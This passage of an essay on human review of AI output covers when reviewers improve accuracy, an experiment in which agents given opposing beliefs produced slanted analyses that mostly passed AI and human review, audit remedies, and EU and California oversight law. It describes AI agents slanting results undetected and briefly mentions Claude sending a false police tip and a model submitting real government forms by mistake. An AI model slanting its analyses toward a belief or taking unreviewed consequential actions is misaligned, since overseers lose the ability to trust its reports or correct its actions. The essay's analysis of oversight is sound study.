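A little algebra explains how this can happen. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability a. The reviewer overturns a share w of its wrong answers and a share c of its right ones. Review changes the overall accuracy by

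(1 − a)w − ac,

which is positive only if w/c is greater than a/(1 − a). With an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. For an assistant that gets one summary in fifty wrong, the ratio is 49. In 1,000 of its summaries, a reviewer who corrects 8 of the 20 wrong ones gains nothing if they also spoil 8 of the 980 right ones.

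Review in an office often works better than this suggests. A buyer who doubts a summary usually checks the bid before changing anything, and so seldom replaces a right figure with a wrong one. A missed error may also do more harm than a needless correction. If it does ten times as much harm, the ratio of 49 falls to 4.9. But as the assistant makes fewer errors, reviewers have to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they get less practice at finding errors.

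Vaccaro and colleagues also set a demanding standard, counting a team that beat people working alone as a failure if the AI alone did better, though few hospitals would let the AI decide alone. According to the Living Library, their search covered January 2020 to June 2023, ending seven months after ChatGPT's release, so most of these experiments predate assistants that give arguments for their answers.

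Later experiments with such assistants had mixed results. People answering unusually hard questions became much less accurate with AI advice, but the Greenfields analysts made fewer serious errors with an agent than a small, self-selected group made without one. Pooled accuracy scores also require an answer key, so they can't show whether reviewers catch slanted advice.

### Opposite conclusions that pass review

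*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) examined advice that contains no obvious error. It used four questions on which researchers disagree: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. Every agent working on a question got the same data and an instruction to analyse them rigorously. Each also got a short paragraph stating one of two opposing beliefs about the answer, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Nobody told the agents to reach a particular result.

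Twenty agents worked with each belief, 160 in all. Each tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and choosing which model to report widened the gap. For example, two agents found nearly identical negative effects of immigration. The one with the anti-immigration belief accepted the finding, while the other suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and adjusted for them.

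On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views that had analysed the same data. When the researchers shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes, the agents still disagreed, but less than half as much.

A model from a different developer then reviewed the 160 reports and passed 137, or 86 per cent. For a sample of 40, three people with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields each judged whether the analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. A majority of the three passed 31 of the 40 reports, or 78 per cent. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, much as a journal's readers would, but not the 99 other analyses that the agent had tried and left out.

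The AI reviewer passed reports on both sides of each question at about the same rate. Stricter review would therefore have reduced the number of reports but probably not the disagreement between the two sides. In an organisation that relies on review to remove slant, diligent reviewers could likewise reject a fair amount while what they approve remains as slanted as before.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing analyses were methodologically sound, but their human reviews cannot establish this. Individual reviewers passed 69 per cent of analyses on average, and the published measure of agreement implies that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60 per cent of the time. If each had passed 69 per cent at random, they would have agreed about 57 per cent of the time. A pass from one of these reviewers was therefore very weak evidence that an analysis was sound. Some of the analyses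 may have had flaws that a better review would have found, which would be a different failure of oversight from the one in the paper's title.

The agents also searched harder for alternatives than most office assistants do, and each started from an explicit belief. But one run took only about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a manager who wanted support for a decision could run several and keep the most favourable result.

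### Remedies for advice

One remedy is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the model's, an approach Green discusses in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). This gives reviewers a position to argue from and leaves a record if they change their minds. In the Greenfields trial, however, analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent favoured the other side, so a prior view is weak protection. The analysts may have held their views loosely, and a written view with reasons might hold up better.

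Specifying part of the analysis in advance doesn't fully solve the problem either. Miao and colleagues told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate and still saw similar gaps between the two beliefs.

The remedy also takes up the time that the assistant was supposed to save, because the hospital's buyer has to read all six bids to form a view of them. But the buyer can spend ten minutes writing down how much a low price should count against a poor repair record. If the memo then uses a different weighting, the committee can ask why.

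Each Greenfields analyst also heard only one side. Asking the assistant for the best case for each option would address this weakness. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on a related idea, in which participants viewed a data analysis agent's work through an interface that showed either one possible analysis or several. The researchers recorded participants' beliefs before and after, as well as the time and mental effort the task took. Those last two measures matter because time and effort are the main drawbacks of asking for each case.

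A committee may read a good case for each option and still not know which to choose. The agents in the forking-paths experiment built respectable arguments for both sides, and a plainly worse supplier would look better than it is if an agent argued for it. The committee would learn more by asking which assumption separates the two cases. On immigration, analyses based on the number of immigrants already in a country tended to show negative effects, while those based on new arrivals tended to show positive ones. A board can discuss which of these measures matters to it without knowing any statistics.

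Labels could show which arguments in a memo came from the model, so that the committee would not mistake the assistant's reasons, repeated by the buyer, for a second opinion. Software can easily label its own text, but the label disappears when somebody retypes the argument, and most Greenfields analysts reused the agent's arguments without saying so. It is also unclear whether readers resist a labelled argument any better. In the Bayreuth experiment, disclosing the bank's interest in the advice made no detectable difference. Labels would probably be more useful to somebody investigating a bad decision a year later.

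### Checking whether the review works

Organisations can measure deference directly with a randomised audit. At the hospital, whenever two suppliers are about equally good, the software would randomly choose which one the summary puts first. The hospital would then compare how often buyers chose supplier B when B came first with how often they chose it when D came first. About 100 purchases in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points.

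An audit can measure how much staff defer to a model by randomising some of the advice they receive. A hospital that makes 1,000 purchases a year can collect enough decisions for this, but a ministry that takes three large decisions a year can't. Randomising advice seems acceptable if the options are close and staff know that audits take place, but much less so if a patient's treatment depends on the choice. To measure how many mistakes staff miss, the hospital could plant known errors in some summaries and count how many the buyers report, as long as somebody corrects any they miss before an order goes out.

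Miao and colleagues propose an audit for a single report. They have agents with different beliefs carry out many analyses of the same question, log all of them and discard those that fail review. The reported result t then gets an m-value,

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result of t or lower, share with a result of t or higher).

If 15 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 0.03. Unlike a p-value, which concerns chance in the data, the m-value indicates how unusual the result is among the results of defensible analyses.

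The researchers applied this method to 897 analyses of immigration by 42 human teams. Of the teams' results, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected if they had been typical of the agents' analyses. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40 per cent for the human teams and 16.7 per cent for the agents. Building the comparison set cost about $100, and a set built with another developer's model gave very similar rankings.

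That similarity is only partly reassuring, because two models with the same blind spot would also agree. If most agents make the same mistake, the correct analysis is the unusual one and gets the suspicious m-value. The m-value also depends on the agents' starting beliefs. A suspicious m-value is a better reason to question a report than to reject it.

A rough version would work for purchasing. The hospital could have the assistant rank the six bids 100 times under different reasonable weightings of price, repairs and contract terms. The choice of weighting hardly matters if B comes first in 90 of the rankings, but if B comes first in only six, the committee should ask why the memo used one of those six weightings.

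### A second adviser

A second opinion helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Models from different vendors often share errors, and the reviewing model in the forking-paths experiment passed most of the reports even though another company had built it. The hospital would get a better second check from a ward sister who has used the pumps and a spreadsheet that adds up the costs in the bids.

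Neither of them depends on what a language model learned in training. The sister has her own biases, perhaps towards the pumps she already knows, but they are unlikely to match the assistant's. The main drawback of asking her is that it takes up her time, so the buyer should ask a specific question, such as how often B's pumps failed last year, instead of sending her the memo. Reading the memo first would also make her answer less independent of it.

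### Remedies for agents that act

When a model acts through tools, an organisation can reserve human review for irreversible actions. Suppose a buyer has five hours a week to check 300 actions by an ordering agent, or one minute for each. If only ten are irreversible and the agent may do the rest without review, the buyer can spend half an hour on each of the ten. The delay from review should be tolerable, since only 0.8 per cent of the actions by customers' agents in Anthropic's data were classed as irreversible.

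Software has to enforce the rule, because a model can be wrong about which step is final. One model submitted real government forms as if another confirmation page would follow. A list of irreversible acts will miss harm that builds up from small, reversible orders. It also won't cover advice, because a ranking can be reversed until somebody signs the contract.

Narrow permissions don't depend on a reviewer's judgement. An order form that rejects orders above £500 does so at any hour, however persuasive the sales representative is. Staff must place every larger order themselves, which is inconvenient, so they may ask for a higher limit, and each increase weakens the protection.

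Being able to stop a task limits the damage only if somebody notices a problem while the task is running. A stop button would not have helped with the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, which nobody noticed for ten weeks. Stopping halfway can also cause harm, for instance if an agent has cancelled a hospital's old pump contract but not yet signed the new one. The hospital would need to decide in advance which steps must happen together.

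### What human involvement means in law

Legislators have relied heavily on human review. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three kinds of rule. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, and an agency can comply with these by adding a person who approves everything. Others protect officials' discretion to overrule the software, but officials may overrule it when it is right. A third kind requires meaningful involvement, for example that officials understand the system, but understanding a system doesn't reliably make people better at spotting its errors.

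Green argues that rules requiring human review can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that knows its software makes mistakes can promise that a person checks every case. When a mistake gets through, the blame falls on that person instead of the agency or the vendor. The argument is most persuasive where the agency wouldn't have used the software without the promise. If it would have used the software anyway, even a weak reviewer catches some errors and gives people somebody to complain to.

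Two laws that begin to apply in 2027 and 2028 contain versions of all three rules.

| | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Disciplining or dismissing employees |
| What human involvement means | People can understand, overrule and stop the system | A person corroborates the output if the employer relied on it "primarily" |
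| Who has the duty | Mainly the company that provides the system | The employer |
| Start | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 1 July 2027 |

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the European dates in July 2026. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Buying infusion pumps isn't on the list, so Article 14 wouldn't cover the hospital's purchasing assistant.

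According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system in a safe state. All of these requirements could be met even if a reviewer deferred every time. The article requires that people be able to overrule the system, as the Greenfields analysts could have done with their agent at any moment. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't mention time or independent information.

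Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the context of its use cause automation bias. They also say that a duty about awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. It is much easier for an inspector to check that staff attended a course on automation bias than to check whether they defer to the system.

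Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person misses 30 per cent of false matches and they judge independently, 9 per cent will get past both. But the second person adds almost nothing if both defer to the system's score. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate.

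California's law is narrower but more concrete. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The reviewer therefore has the authority to overrule the system. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer who finds in the employee's file that the absence was protected leave can stop the dismissal.

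The protection depends on the reviewer opening that file. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, his office promised "independent verification" (*McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*). But the final law lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data the system used. A reviewer who looks only at the timecards will find the same absences as the software and confirm them. That reviewer has deferred to the system but has probably complied with the law, unless the courts read "corroborate" more strictly.

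National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". Once an employee shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. A manager might sincerely testify that the decision was their own. More than half of the Greenfields analysts felt that way about recommendations that an agent had shaped. The law's definition of an automated system is also partly uncertain. It covers "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation, and lawyers may dispute whether that includes a long summary of a personnel file.

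The dismissed employee may be the best reviewer, with independent information and a strong reason to use it. The law requires employers who relied primarily on a system to tell the employee so in writing, and to describe the employee's data on request. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have given the employee a copy of the last 12 months of data instead of a description, which would have made errors easier to find. The notice also arrives with the decision, when the employee has already lost the job, and the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. The law does not cover hiring. A broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered it, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

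Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification and evidence. Before dismissing anybody, a Californian employer could similarly test its oversight by giving managers old cases with known answers, including the employee on protected leave, and counting how many wrong flags they reject.
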